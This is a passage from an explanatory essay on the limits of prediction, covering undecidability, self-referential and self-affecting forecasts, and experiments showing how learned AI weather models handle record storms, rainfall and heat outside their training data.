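A type of question is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. The classic example is whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always answer this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, stops if H's answer is "runs forever", and runs forever if the answer is "stops". H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Alan Turing proved this in 1936.

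Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that the same problem arises in physics. A single particle moving under suitable forces in three dimensions can imitate any computer, and it enters a certain region only if the imitated program stops. Even someone who knew the particle's exact starting state would have no general method for telling whether it will ever get there. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing Turing Complete Euler Flows in Dimension 3*, extended this to fluids by constructing a steady flow of a frictionless fluid in a specially designed curved space. No program can always tell whether a speck drifting in this flow will ever enter a given region.

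This is a stronger kind of unpredictability than chaos, but it matters little for practical questions about harm, which nearly always have a deadline. Whether a speck will reach a region within a hundred years is decidable, because a program can follow the speck for a hundred years and then stop. The calculation may still need more computing power than the predictor has. Undecidability also means only that no method works for every starting state, so a predictor may still get the right answer for almost all the states that occur.

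The constructions also need unlimited precision, because the digits of the particle's position serve as the computer's memory. On a table one metre wide, a measurement accurate to the width of an atom distinguishes about 10¹⁰ positions in each direction, or about 33 binary digits. A machine with a fixed memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so its long-term behaviour is decidable. Random disturbances weaken the constructions further. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs Computational Intractability in Dynamics*, proved for a broad class of systems that a little noise makes the long-run statistics computable, even when they would not be computable without it.

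### Predictors inside the world they predict

Turing's program D defeats H by responding to H's answer. *Physical Limits of Inference* (Wolpert, 2008) showed that a similar problem affects any predictor that is part of the world it predicts, whatever the laws of physics and however powerful its computer. Wolpert defines an inference device as anything that a person can set up with a yes-or-no question about the world and that then produces an answer. No device can correctly answer every such question, because one of them is "Will your answer be no?" Whichever answer the device gives, the other one is correct.

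The theorem also covers pairs of devices, provided that any setting of one can be combined with any setting of the other. Device A could be set to predict whether B will answer yes, and device B to predict whether A will answer no. If A is right, the two answers are the same, and if B is right, they differ. At least one must be wrong, so the devices cannot both predict each other infallibly.

A predictor that plans its own actions can avoid much of this difficulty by forecasting the outcome of each possible action, without forecasting which one it will choose. For example, it can forecast what would happen if it opened a valve and what would happen if it left the valve closed, and then decide. Each forecast takes the action as given, so neither depends on the decision.

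A rival of equal power is harder to predict. If two predictors try to simulate each other in full, each must also simulate the other's simulation of itself, and so on without end. A rival can also deliberately make itself unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses by a fair coin flip will lose only half the time on average, however intelligent the opponent. The opponent can still foresee both moves and give each a probability of one half. In a real conflict, though, a capable rival will look for a move its opponent has not thought of, and so may create an unknown unknown for that opponent.

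### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even people who aren't the forecaster's rivals can upset a forecast by reading it and changing their plans. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved that a public forecast can still be correct if people's reaction to it is continuous and stays within fixed bounds.

Imagine a beach car park with 100 spaces. If the published forecast is that p cars will come, then 80 − 0.5p cars come, because some drivers stay away when they expect a crowd. A forecast of 80 brings only 40 cars, and a forecast of 40 brings 60. To find the forecast that comes true, set the outcome equal to the forecast:

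p = 80 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 80 and p ≈ 53.3.

The same argument works for any continuous reaction that keeps the number of cars between 0 and 100. At a forecast of 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 100 it cannot be higher, so some forecast from 0 to 100 must equal its outcome.

This calculation requires the forecaster to know how drivers react. A forecaster who doesn't know can publish each day the number of cars that came the day before. Starting from 80, the forecasts go 40, 60, 50, 55 and 52.5, and they approach 53.3. If drivers react more strongly, so that 150 − 2p cars come, the correct forecast is 50, but a forecaster who starts at 51 gets 48, then 54, then 42, and the error doubles each time. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the same process in machine-learning models whose use changes the data they are meant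 to predict. They proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a car-park forecaster who minimises squared error, their condition is that adding one car to the forecast changes the number of cars that come by less than one.

When publishing a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose depositors withdraw their money if the published chance of a bank's failure is above 50 percent, and the bank then has a 95 percent chance of failing, compared with 5 percent otherwise. A forecast of either 95 percent or 5 percent would be accurate if published. A forecaster that publishes the higher number will probably cause the bank to fail and still have an excellent record for accuracy. To foresee this, the forecaster has to model the effect of publication, which a model fitted only to unpublished forecasts would not include.

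In other cases no published forecast can be accurate, because people act to prevent whatever they hear is likely. Suppose engineers reinforce a dam only if the published chance of collapse is above 50 percent, and reinforcement reduces the chance from 80 percent to 5 percent. The chance stays at 80 percent if the forecast is 50 percent or less and falls to 5 percent if the forecast is higher, so every possible forecast is wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani's proof doesn't apply here because it requires a continuous reaction, and this one jumps at 50 percent.

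The forecaster can still accurately publish that the dam has an 80 percent chance of collapse without reinforcement and a 5 percent chance with it. Even an inaccurate warning of 80 percent would save the dam, so the forecaster can foresee the collapse without having an accurate forecast to publish. Reassurance is more dangerous, because a forecaster who correctly expects the engineers to act, and therefore publishes 5 percent, gives them a reason not to.

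### How much each limit matters in practice

The reactions of other agents probably constrain a real predictor most. They can make a forecast wrong within hours, and their effect grows as the predictor gains influence, because more people act on what it publishes and rivals have more reason to study it. A predictor can learn how people react to familiar kinds of forecast, but when it does something for the first time, there may be no record of similar reactions to learn from.

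Computing time matters less often, since many dangers show up in quantities such as pressure or temperature that a predictor can forecast without tracking every part of the system. Predicting a harm that depends on fine detail can take impractically long, although faster computers and better mathematics both shorten the time. Wolpert's theorem is a weaker constraint. It guarantees that every predictor will be wrong about some question, but that question may be of no practical interest. Undecidability matters least, because an engineer asking whether a dam will last a hundred years needs an answer only for a finite time and can tolerate a small error in it.

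## Experiments on what AI weather models fail to learn

Weather is a good field for studying how learned predictors fail, because learned models already beat physics-based ones on many standard measures and researchers can retrain some of them on altered data. A physics-based weather model uses the equations of motion to calculate how forces and heat change the air in each box of its grid over a few minutes, with approximate formulas for anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud. Most learned models contain no equations of motion. They consist of a neural network N, a large adjustable formula that turns the state x of the atmosphere at one time into an estimate of its state some hours later:

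x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)).

The time step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. In Pangu-Weather, x consists of 69 numbers, such as temperatures and wind speeds at various heights, for each of about a million points on the globe. The training data cover about 40 years and come from ERA5, the European forecasting centre's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the state that followed and adjusts the network to reduce the error. To make a ten-day forecast with a six-hour step, the forecaster runs the network 40 times, feeding each output back in as the next input.

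Few people expected AI weather models to work so well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from past data would need 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was for a method that searches the records for a day almost identical to today. A neural network instead fits one smooth rule to all the days at once, though that rule may not hold in conditions absent from the data.

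### Storms removed from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on tropical cyclones, a class of storms that includes hurricanes and typhoons, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is absent from the training data. The team created artificial gray swans by deleting strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model from Nvidia.

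Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the team deleted from one training set every state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top three classes on the hurricane scale. To separate the effect of missing storms from that of having less data, a second set lost the same number of states but kept all the strong storms. A third set lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific, a fourth lacked them only in the North Atlantic, and a fifth was complete. The team trained five networks on each set from different random starting values and tested all 25 networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

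The networks trained without any strong storms predicted the storms' tracks about as well as the fully trained ones. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare. But they badly underestimated the storms' intensity. In 2023 Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all forecasts from the networks trained on the complete data, and from those trained with only other weather removed, showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days.

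The pattern was the same across all 20 storms. When the forecasts started after a storm had already passed the 988 hPa threshold, these networks predicted that it would weaken back towards the range in their training data. Nothing in the output indicated an error, and the usual scores didn't reveal it either, because these networks did as well as the others on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms.

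The training data did contain equally low pressures, in middle-latitude storms. These pressures did not help, probably because middle-latitude storms work differently from tropical cyclones. Heat from condensing water vapour drives a tropical cyclone, and its winds strengthen as its pressure falls. Middle-latitude storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their winds can be light even when the pressure is very low.

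Training on strong cyclones in another ocean helped much more. The networks trained without strong storms in one basin still forecast that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the fully trained networks. The networks could instead have learned a separate rule for each ocean, because their inputs include clues about location.

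Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a basic law. Above the layer of air near the surface, the forces in a cyclone nearly balance:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a measure of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, and the right side is the outward push from the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the networks trained on the complete data violated it about as much as forecasts from those trained without strong storms. The networks trained on the complete data had therefore learned to forecast strong cyclones without learning this law, so requiring a network to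 satisfy it might not fix the failure.

A physics-based model solves the same equations for weak and strong cyclones, so it can simulate a Category 5 storm without a record of one. A predictor that reasoned from physical laws could therefore have known what FourCastNet did not. The experiment is good evidence of a weakness in one way of learning, but it does not establish a limit on what a predictor could know.

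### Dubai's record rain

On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that the city's airport recorded 144 mm of rain in a day, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, the peak was 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for the area in the training data. Yet two learned models, GraphCast and the European centre's AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead.

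*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) considered two explanations for how the models predicted the 2024 Dubai storm. They might have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai, or they might have applied what they learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the paper calls translocation. ERA5 contains many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The team trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no storm of this type outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for the 2024 storm then fell to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

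This is strong evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Dubai depend on data from elsewhere. But the altered data contained false examples, in which storms that should have brought heavy rain brought only 30 mm, so the result is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate. The cyclone experiment is a cleaner test of extrapolation because it deleted storms instead of altering them.

*Translocation* also changes what counts as unprecedented. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that a storm can break every local record and still resemble others in a global training set. Whether an event is new to a learned model depends on whether the training data contain any event with the same mechanism, regardless of location.

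Models can also underpredict events within that range. Sun and colleagues looked at five storms with 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, less than the 126 mm maximum for such storms in the training data, and found that GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Rarity may be part of the reason, but the scoring used in training also favours blurred forecasts. Suppose 100 mm falls in one grid box and none in the next. A forecast with the right amount in the wrong box has a total squared error of 100² + 100² = 20,000, while a forecast of 50 mm in each box has an error of only 50² + 50² = 5,000. Training therefore favours spreading the rain out when its position is uncertain. FuXi, a third learned model, shows this effect. It predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, so it could exceed the local record when the storm's position was less uncertain.

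### Networks that predict the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for what such networks miss even in ordinary weather. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same data, one to predict the next state and the other to predict the previous one. On ERA5, the forward network kept useful skill for 9.1 days and the backward network for 6.5 days.

The surprising part is that the backward network worked at all, because running the equations of the atmosphere backwards fails almost at once. The flow of heat along a metal bar is a simple example. If the temperature varies along the bar in ripples, with k measuring how closely spaced they are, conduction shrinks the ripples in proportion to e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how well the metal spreads heat. In reverse, a small error of relative size ε grows as εe^(κk²t) and swamps the calculation after a time

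t = ln(1/ε)/(κk²).

Halving the width of the ripples doubles k and cuts this time to a quarter, so the finest details ruin the calculation first. Ordinary computer arithmetic, with its 16 digits, raises ln(1/ε) to only about 37. The air also smooths out small differences, and a backward calculation has to recreate them from almost nothing.

The networks avoid this because their training data leave out most of the fine detail. The backward network estimates which earlier large-scale state best fits the present one, rather than running equations in reverse. Its training examples include only states the atmosphere has actually been in.

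The same networks lack the real butterfly effect, the very fast growth of the smallest errors. *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that tiny disturbances in a learned model did not show this rapid early growth. The University of Munich, where Craig works, noted that such a model would greatly overestimate how far ahead weather is predictable. *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) tested several more models. Some showed no rapid growth, and in the others it came only from noise in the computer's arithmetic. If GraphCast has the same fault, this is a further reason for caution about Vonich and Hakim's month-long hindcasts.

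The learned models are still chaotic, and their errors grow exponentially, but small errors grow at the same rate as large ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that learned and physics-based models behave alike when errors are as large as those in real measurements, so this flaw matters little for forecasts made from today's observations. It matters more when someone uses a learned model to estimate how much forecasts would improve with better observations.

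### Why leaving out small scales improves forecasts

To find the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues turned to Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere whose equations are known exactly. It has eight slow variables X₁ to X₈, arranged in a ring, which stand for large-scale weather. Each is linked to 32 small, fast variables Y, which stand for processes such as clouds. With the study's settings, each slow variable obeys

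dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (the sum of its 32 Y's).

The first term represents the effect of neighbouring regions, the second friction, and the number 20 a steady supply of energy. The team trained 12 networks with the same design, six to forecast and six to predict the past. Half received only the X's and half all 264 variables. The networks used time steps one, five or ten times as long as that of the program that had solved the equations.

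The networks with only the X's and the longest step behaved like the weather models. They forecast well, predicted the past with some skill, and had no butterfly effect. The networks with all the variables and the shortest step behaved much more like the true equations. Small errors grew very fast in them and their predictions of the past blew up, but their forecasts of the X's had errors about seven times as large as those of the first networks.

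The growth rates explain much of this difference. In the true system, small errors in the X's grow at a rate λ of about 22 per unit of time, where one unit is roughly five days of weather. In the network with only the X's and the longest step, the rate is about 2.8. By the horizon formula, making a tiny starting error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast horizon by about a day and a half in the true system, but by about 12 days in the network.

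A network without the Y's can still forecast the X's because it learns the average effect of the small variables on the large ones. It does not have to track the small variables, whose errors quickly spread to the large ones. This resembles Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse descriptions of cellular automata, except that theirs were exact and this one holds only on average. Physics-based models usually improve with finer detail because they rely less on approximate formulas for small processes. A network learns its own substitute for those formulas from the data, so it has less to gain from the detail, which still makes errors grow faster.

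Faster growth may not be the whole explanation, though. The network that received all 264 variables had a harder task and learned it less accurately. With the shortest time step, its single-step error in the X's was 0.038, compared with 0.0056 for the network that received only the X's.

The team then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which have time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Shorter steps capture faster processes. The range of skilful forecasts fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour version to 2.0 days with the one-hour version, while the growth of small disturbances came to resemble the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this growth is the real butterfly effect, because ERA5 still lacks the smallest scales and the one-hour version can become unstable near the poles. The one-hour version also runs on its own output 48 times in two days, so its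 errors have many more chances to build up. The Pangu-Weather runs don't show whether a short step is enough by itself, but in Lorenz 96, shortening the step did not produce the fast growth when the network had only the X's, which suggests that it isn't.

Leaving out detail is therefore sensible when forecasting next week's large-scale weather, and weather modellers have long removed sound waves from their equations for a similar reason. Unlike sound waves, however, small-scale processes have a real effect on the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether leaving these processes out helps to explain why learned models struggle with gray swans, but their experiments don't answer this. A network that has learned only the average effect of clouds cannot predict what happens when something changes the clouds themselves, unless its training data include similar changes.

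### Models that produce many forecasts

Developers train newer learned models to produce an ensemble of forecasts with a realistic spread. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these models with the European centre's physics-based ensemble. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS are purely learned, while NeuralGCM-ENS is a hybrid that solves equations for large-scale motion and uses a neural network for the rest. Each model made 50 five-day forecasts starting on 26 June 2021, a day of strong storms over North America.

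In all four models, the differences between forecasts spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. But the paper concludes that the models fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. This date was a poor test for three of the models, because their forecasts already differed as much at small scales as the physics-based ones did, which left no room for growth. The hybrid's forecasts started with less than a tenth of that spread at a scale of 400 km, and the spread did not show the expected growth.

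In the test's physics-based ensemble, small-scale motion lost energy over the five days as larger motions gained it. The hybrid came closest to reproducing this transfer, although it had too little small-scale energy. The purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not move it correctly between scales, and in GenCast and AIFS-ENS energy accumulated at small scales. A model can therefore match the atmosphere's statistics at each moment while misrepresenting the process that produces them.

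### From controlled data to current models

The cyclone and Lorenz 96 experiments can identify causes because the networks they compare differ only in their training data. But each FourCastNet took about a week to train on four specialised processors, or about 700 processor-days for all 25, so Sun and colleagues used an older model that takes less computing to train and studied only one type of extreme weather. They expect the result to hold for newer models that learn in the same way, although they say that other extremes might be learnable from weaker examples.

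The best current models train on records that include Category 5 cyclones, and some also use other sources of data. The cyclone experiment, which removed strong storms from the training data, is therefore relevant to how these models will handle storms stronger than any in their records, but not to how they will handle the next Category 5 storm. Ordinary accuracy scores can't show how well the models would forecast those stronger storms, because in the experiment the scores were the same whether or not the training data included the strong storms.

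Giving rare events more weight in training, a common remedy for scarce data, cannot help when there are no examples of the event. A more promising approach is to use physics to generate the examples. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a version of NeuralGCM to search for small changes to the weather of September 2022 that would turn Hurricane Fiona, which went to Canada, towards the US coast. The search produced a storm with a central pressure of 919 hPa, lower than the 940 hPa of Hurricane Sandy, which struck that coast in 2012. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close.

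Such storms could fill gaps in a training set, although the method does not give their probability and the model was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. Hakim and Agrawal also had to specify the outcome they wanted, a very low pressure near where Sandy came ashore. The method can therefore add a missing kind of disaster to the data only if someone can describe it first.

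## How AI weather models do on real storms and record heat

Google DeepMind's hurricane model led forecasts of hurricane tracks in 2026, the second season in a row that a learned model has done so. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, the model had beaten every other publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day forecasts were up to 30 percent more accurate than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters consult it before issuing their own. Part of that gap may be deliberate, because the center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts from changing sharply every six hours while people plan evacuations. Even so, the model qualifies as a superhuman predictor of hurricane tracks.

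In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted a track to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin, on 9 October. But *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the model was less accurate than the center's blend of several models at forecasting the storm's strength. Isaias is also only one storm, and it was the season's only Atlantic hurricane (WeatherNation, *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up*, 2026), so most of the year's evidence comes from the Pacific.

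Learned models have more trouble forecasting a storm's strength than its track. Up to September, DeepMind's model had only matched the official forecasts of strength. In the 2025 season, the European centre's AI model forecast strength less accurately than a simple climatological average. In August 2026 the centre introduced a light correction that cut the model's strength error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms. If a simple correction can remove most of an error, the error is largely a consistent bias, and the forecasts already contained much of the information they seemed to lack.

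### The records of 2020

Average scores are a poor guide to how well a model forecasts extreme weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested extremes separately in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, comparing GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For each grid point on land and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Anything beyond those values in 2020 counted as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are not all separate events, since a single heatwave can produce thousands of records by covering many grid points for several days.

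Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly beat HRES. On record-breaking weather alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and they predicted too few records of every kind. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, while HRES's error on cold records barely changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues infer that the learned models, unlike physics-based models, behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data.

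Scoring only the record days can mislead, since a forecaster who predicted a record every day would score well on the days when one occurred. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran another comparison using only cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had predicted a record, and HRES was again more accurate. They also raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts in proportion to their usual variability, to test whether GraphCast was identifying the right days but predicting values that weren't extreme enough. HRES still gave fewer false alarms for the same share of records caught.

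### Why an average understates extremes

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this comparison is unfair. The three learned models were trained to minimise squared error, which pushes them towards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES calculates one possible course of the weather.

Suppose that a town's July record is 38 °C and that, three days ahead, ten outcomes are equally likely. In two of them hot air arrives and the temperature reaches 40 °C. In the other eight it stays at 30 °C. The average is

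(2 × 40 + 8 × 30)/10 = 32 °C.

Over 100 such days, the town will have about 20 records, and a model that forecasts 32 °C every time will predict none of them, falling 8 degrees short each time. Yet 32 °C has the smallest mean squared error of any constant forecast, at 16 compared with 20 for 30 °C. A single number cannot express the chance of a record, so a low forecast of this kind doesn't mean that a record is unlikely.

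Averaging can therefore explain why the learned models predicted too few records, but not, on its own, why HRES was closer on the days when records occurred. A second model that picks one of the ten outcomes at random each day would forecast 40 °C on about 20 of the 100 days, which is the right number, but only about four of those would be record days. On the other 16 record days it would be 10 degrees too low, so its average shortfall on record days would be 16 × 10/20 = 8 degrees, the same as for the model that forecasts the average.

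HRES must therefore have had another advantage, or a tendency to forecast temperatures that were too high. Wessel and colleagues found that when records occurred in 2022, HRES's forecast was above the average of the European centre's physics-based ensemble more than 80 percent of the time. A randomly chosen member of an evenly spread ensemble would be above it only about half the time. HRES had a finer grid than the ensemble that year and started from the centre's best estimate of the atmosphere, which may explain the difference. Averaging also does not explain HRES's large advantage in the first few days well, because the possible outcomes differ least then. However, Wessel and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which learned models, after an optimal statistical correction, carried more information about extremes than physics-based ones.

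### Ensembles and the heat of 2022

Comparing ensembles avoids the problem, because both kinds of model then produce many possible outcomes. Developers have to train a learned model differently to get a useful ensemble. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe FGN, the design behind Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. During training, FGN makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of each outcome y, and its penalty is

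½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

The first part favours forecasts close to the outcome, and the second favours forecasts that differ from each other. In the town example, a model that always forecasts 32 °C has an average penalty of 3.2, and one that always forecasts 30 °C has a penalty of 2. A model that draws both forecasts at random from the ten outcomes does best, with a penalty of 1.6. Training therefore favours an ensemble in which about a fifth of the forecasts predict the record.

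Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, with the physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022, using forecasts made 12 hours to five days ahead. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for WeatherGen. Anyone who estimated the probability of a temperature from the share of forecasts that reached it would have given those records a probability of zero.

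For example, four and a half days before 19 July 2022, all the models gave similar temperature forecasts for London. As the day approached, the physics-based forecasts converged, and at both 36 and 12 hours ahead every one of them was below the actual temperature. The learned models, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

Wessel and colleagues adjusted the physics-based model's average and spread with a simple formula fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of missed records fell to between 9 and 16 percent, about the same as for WeatherNext 2, so the original misses don't show that the physics-based model lacked some mechanism behind extreme heat. But the correction went too far, and records occurred only 72 percent as often as the corrected forecasts implied, compared with 97 percent for WeatherNext 2. The Brier score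 is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). On this score, three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 24 percent better than the uncorrected ensemble, WeatherGen was 21 percent better, and the corrected ensemble was 14 percent better.

The ranking depends partly on which estimate of the actual weather the researchers use. Their main test used the starting states of HRES forecasts, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the learned models still missed fewer records, but the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. Every physics-based forecast was too low for 62 to 63 percent of the station records, compared with 50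 to 52 percent for the learned models. Some of these misses are unavoidable for models of this kind, because a thermometer measures one spot and each grid point represents an area about 25 km across.

### Cyclones with the right track and weak winds

Temperature is one of the easier quantities to forecast because it varies smoothly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on a harder case, 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. They could compare tracks for 41 of the 53 storms in 2025, because too few forecasts had reproduced the other 12. For about 90 percent of the 41, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. The operational GenCast did so for 78 percent.

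Both learned models underestimated peak winds, especially at short and medium ranges, and their forecasts differed too little from one another. The physics-based ensemble's peak winds were, on average, within 10 percent of the reference. The training data are a likely cause of the learned models' weak winds. ERA5 itself understates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would do the same. The learned models' storms still resembled those in ERA5 after further training on more detailed data.

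The cyclones that FGN and GenCast produced were too weak, but the relation between wind and pressure was nearly right. Stronger winds go with lower central pressure, and when Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the forecasts by each, the correlation between the rankings was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. The models had therefore learned much of how a cyclone's wind varies with its pressure.

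DeepMind's hurricane model, which forecasts intensity about as well as official forecasts do, is an extended version of FGN. Alet and colleagues describe an early version that learned to predict cyclones directly and, in their internal tests, forecast intensity much better than the standard model. That would explain why the weakness is smaller in the hurricane season's figures than in the benchmark. The benchmark included only storms that had formed, so it does not measure how often a model predicts a cyclone that never appears.

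### Whether the records were new to the models

Both heat studies define records separately for each place and time of year, and Wessel and colleagues also for each hour of the day. So a January day in Siberia can break the local record at a temperature that is common there in April and normal for January in much of Europe. Zhang and colleagues count every record as out of distribution because it lies outside the local range in the baseline data. But a learned model can apply what it learned in one region to another, as GraphCast apparently did for Dubai's rain, so a local record may have many close precedents in its training data. Neither study separated records with such precedents from those without.

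The test year itself was not always new to the model either:

| Model | Training data | Test | Was the test year new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather and FuXi | 1979–2017 | Records of 2020 | Yes |
| GraphCast | 1979–2019 | Records of 2020 | Yes |
| GraphCast, operational version | Further training on 2016–2021 | Records of 2020 | No |
| WeatherGen | Up to the end of 2021 | Heat of 2022 | Yes |
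| WeatherNext 2 (FGN) | Not stated for these forecasts | Heat of 2022 | Uncertain |
| FGN and operational GenCast | Years before 2025 | Cyclones of 2025 | Yes |

The operational GraphCast's further training included 2020, yet it still did worse than HRES on that year's records. A lack of examples therefore cannot be the whole reason for its errors. Averaging, the rarity of the examples or some real advantage of HRES must also have contributed.

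WeatherNext 2's results for 2022 need more caution because the model may have been trained on data from that year. Alet and colleagues used 2022 to check FGN's design during development, then included it in the final research model's training data. Google's description of the forecast archive that Wessel and colleagues used gives no training cut-off for the 2022 forecasts. WeatherGen's forecasts don't have this problem, because its developers trained each year's version only on earlier data. WeatherGen also missed far fewer records than the physics-based ensemble, so the main finding doesn't depend on WeatherNext 2.

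Even for WeatherGen, some of the 2022 records did not exceed everything in the training data for the same location. Wessel and colleagues defined records against a 1979 to 2017 baseline, but WeatherGen also trained on data from 2018 to 2021. Paris, one of the cities in their case study, was hotter in July 2019 than on 19 July 2022.

These results are compatible with the experiment in which networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that such storms would weaken. Averaging cannot explain that failure, because networks of the same design did forecast strong cyclones when their training data included them. The networks that failed had trained on no strong tropical cyclones from any ocean, whereas the models in the 2025 benchmark had trained on decades of them. Most likely, a learned model can forecast a local record if its training data contain similar weather somewhere, and often cannot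 if they contain none.

The heat of 2022 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Retraining WeatherGen without the hottest weather from anywhere in the world would test it directly, and Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments of this type. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have the same trouble with records as single forecasts, since both learn from the same history. WeatherGen's results are good evidence against that for local heat records, but they don't show how well learned ensembles would predict an event stronger than anything in the global data.

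Such events are rare in real seasons. Hurricane Polo, in the eastern Pacific, was among the most intense storms of 2026, with a central pressure of 892 hPa. But Hurricane Patricia reached a lower pressure in the same ocean in 2015, and all these models were trained on data from that year.

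## Learned predictors of proteins, orbits and Go outside their training data

In familiar weather, a model that has learned how storms work will usually give the same forecast as one that only matches new storms to similar past ones. Researchers can tell the two apart by testing them where their forecasts would differ, such as on the strong cyclones withheld from FourCastNet's training data. Similar tests exist for learned predictors of protein structures, planetary orbits, materials and the game of Go. People know the underlying laws or rules in all these fields, so they can work out the correct prediction.

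### Drugs in altered pockets

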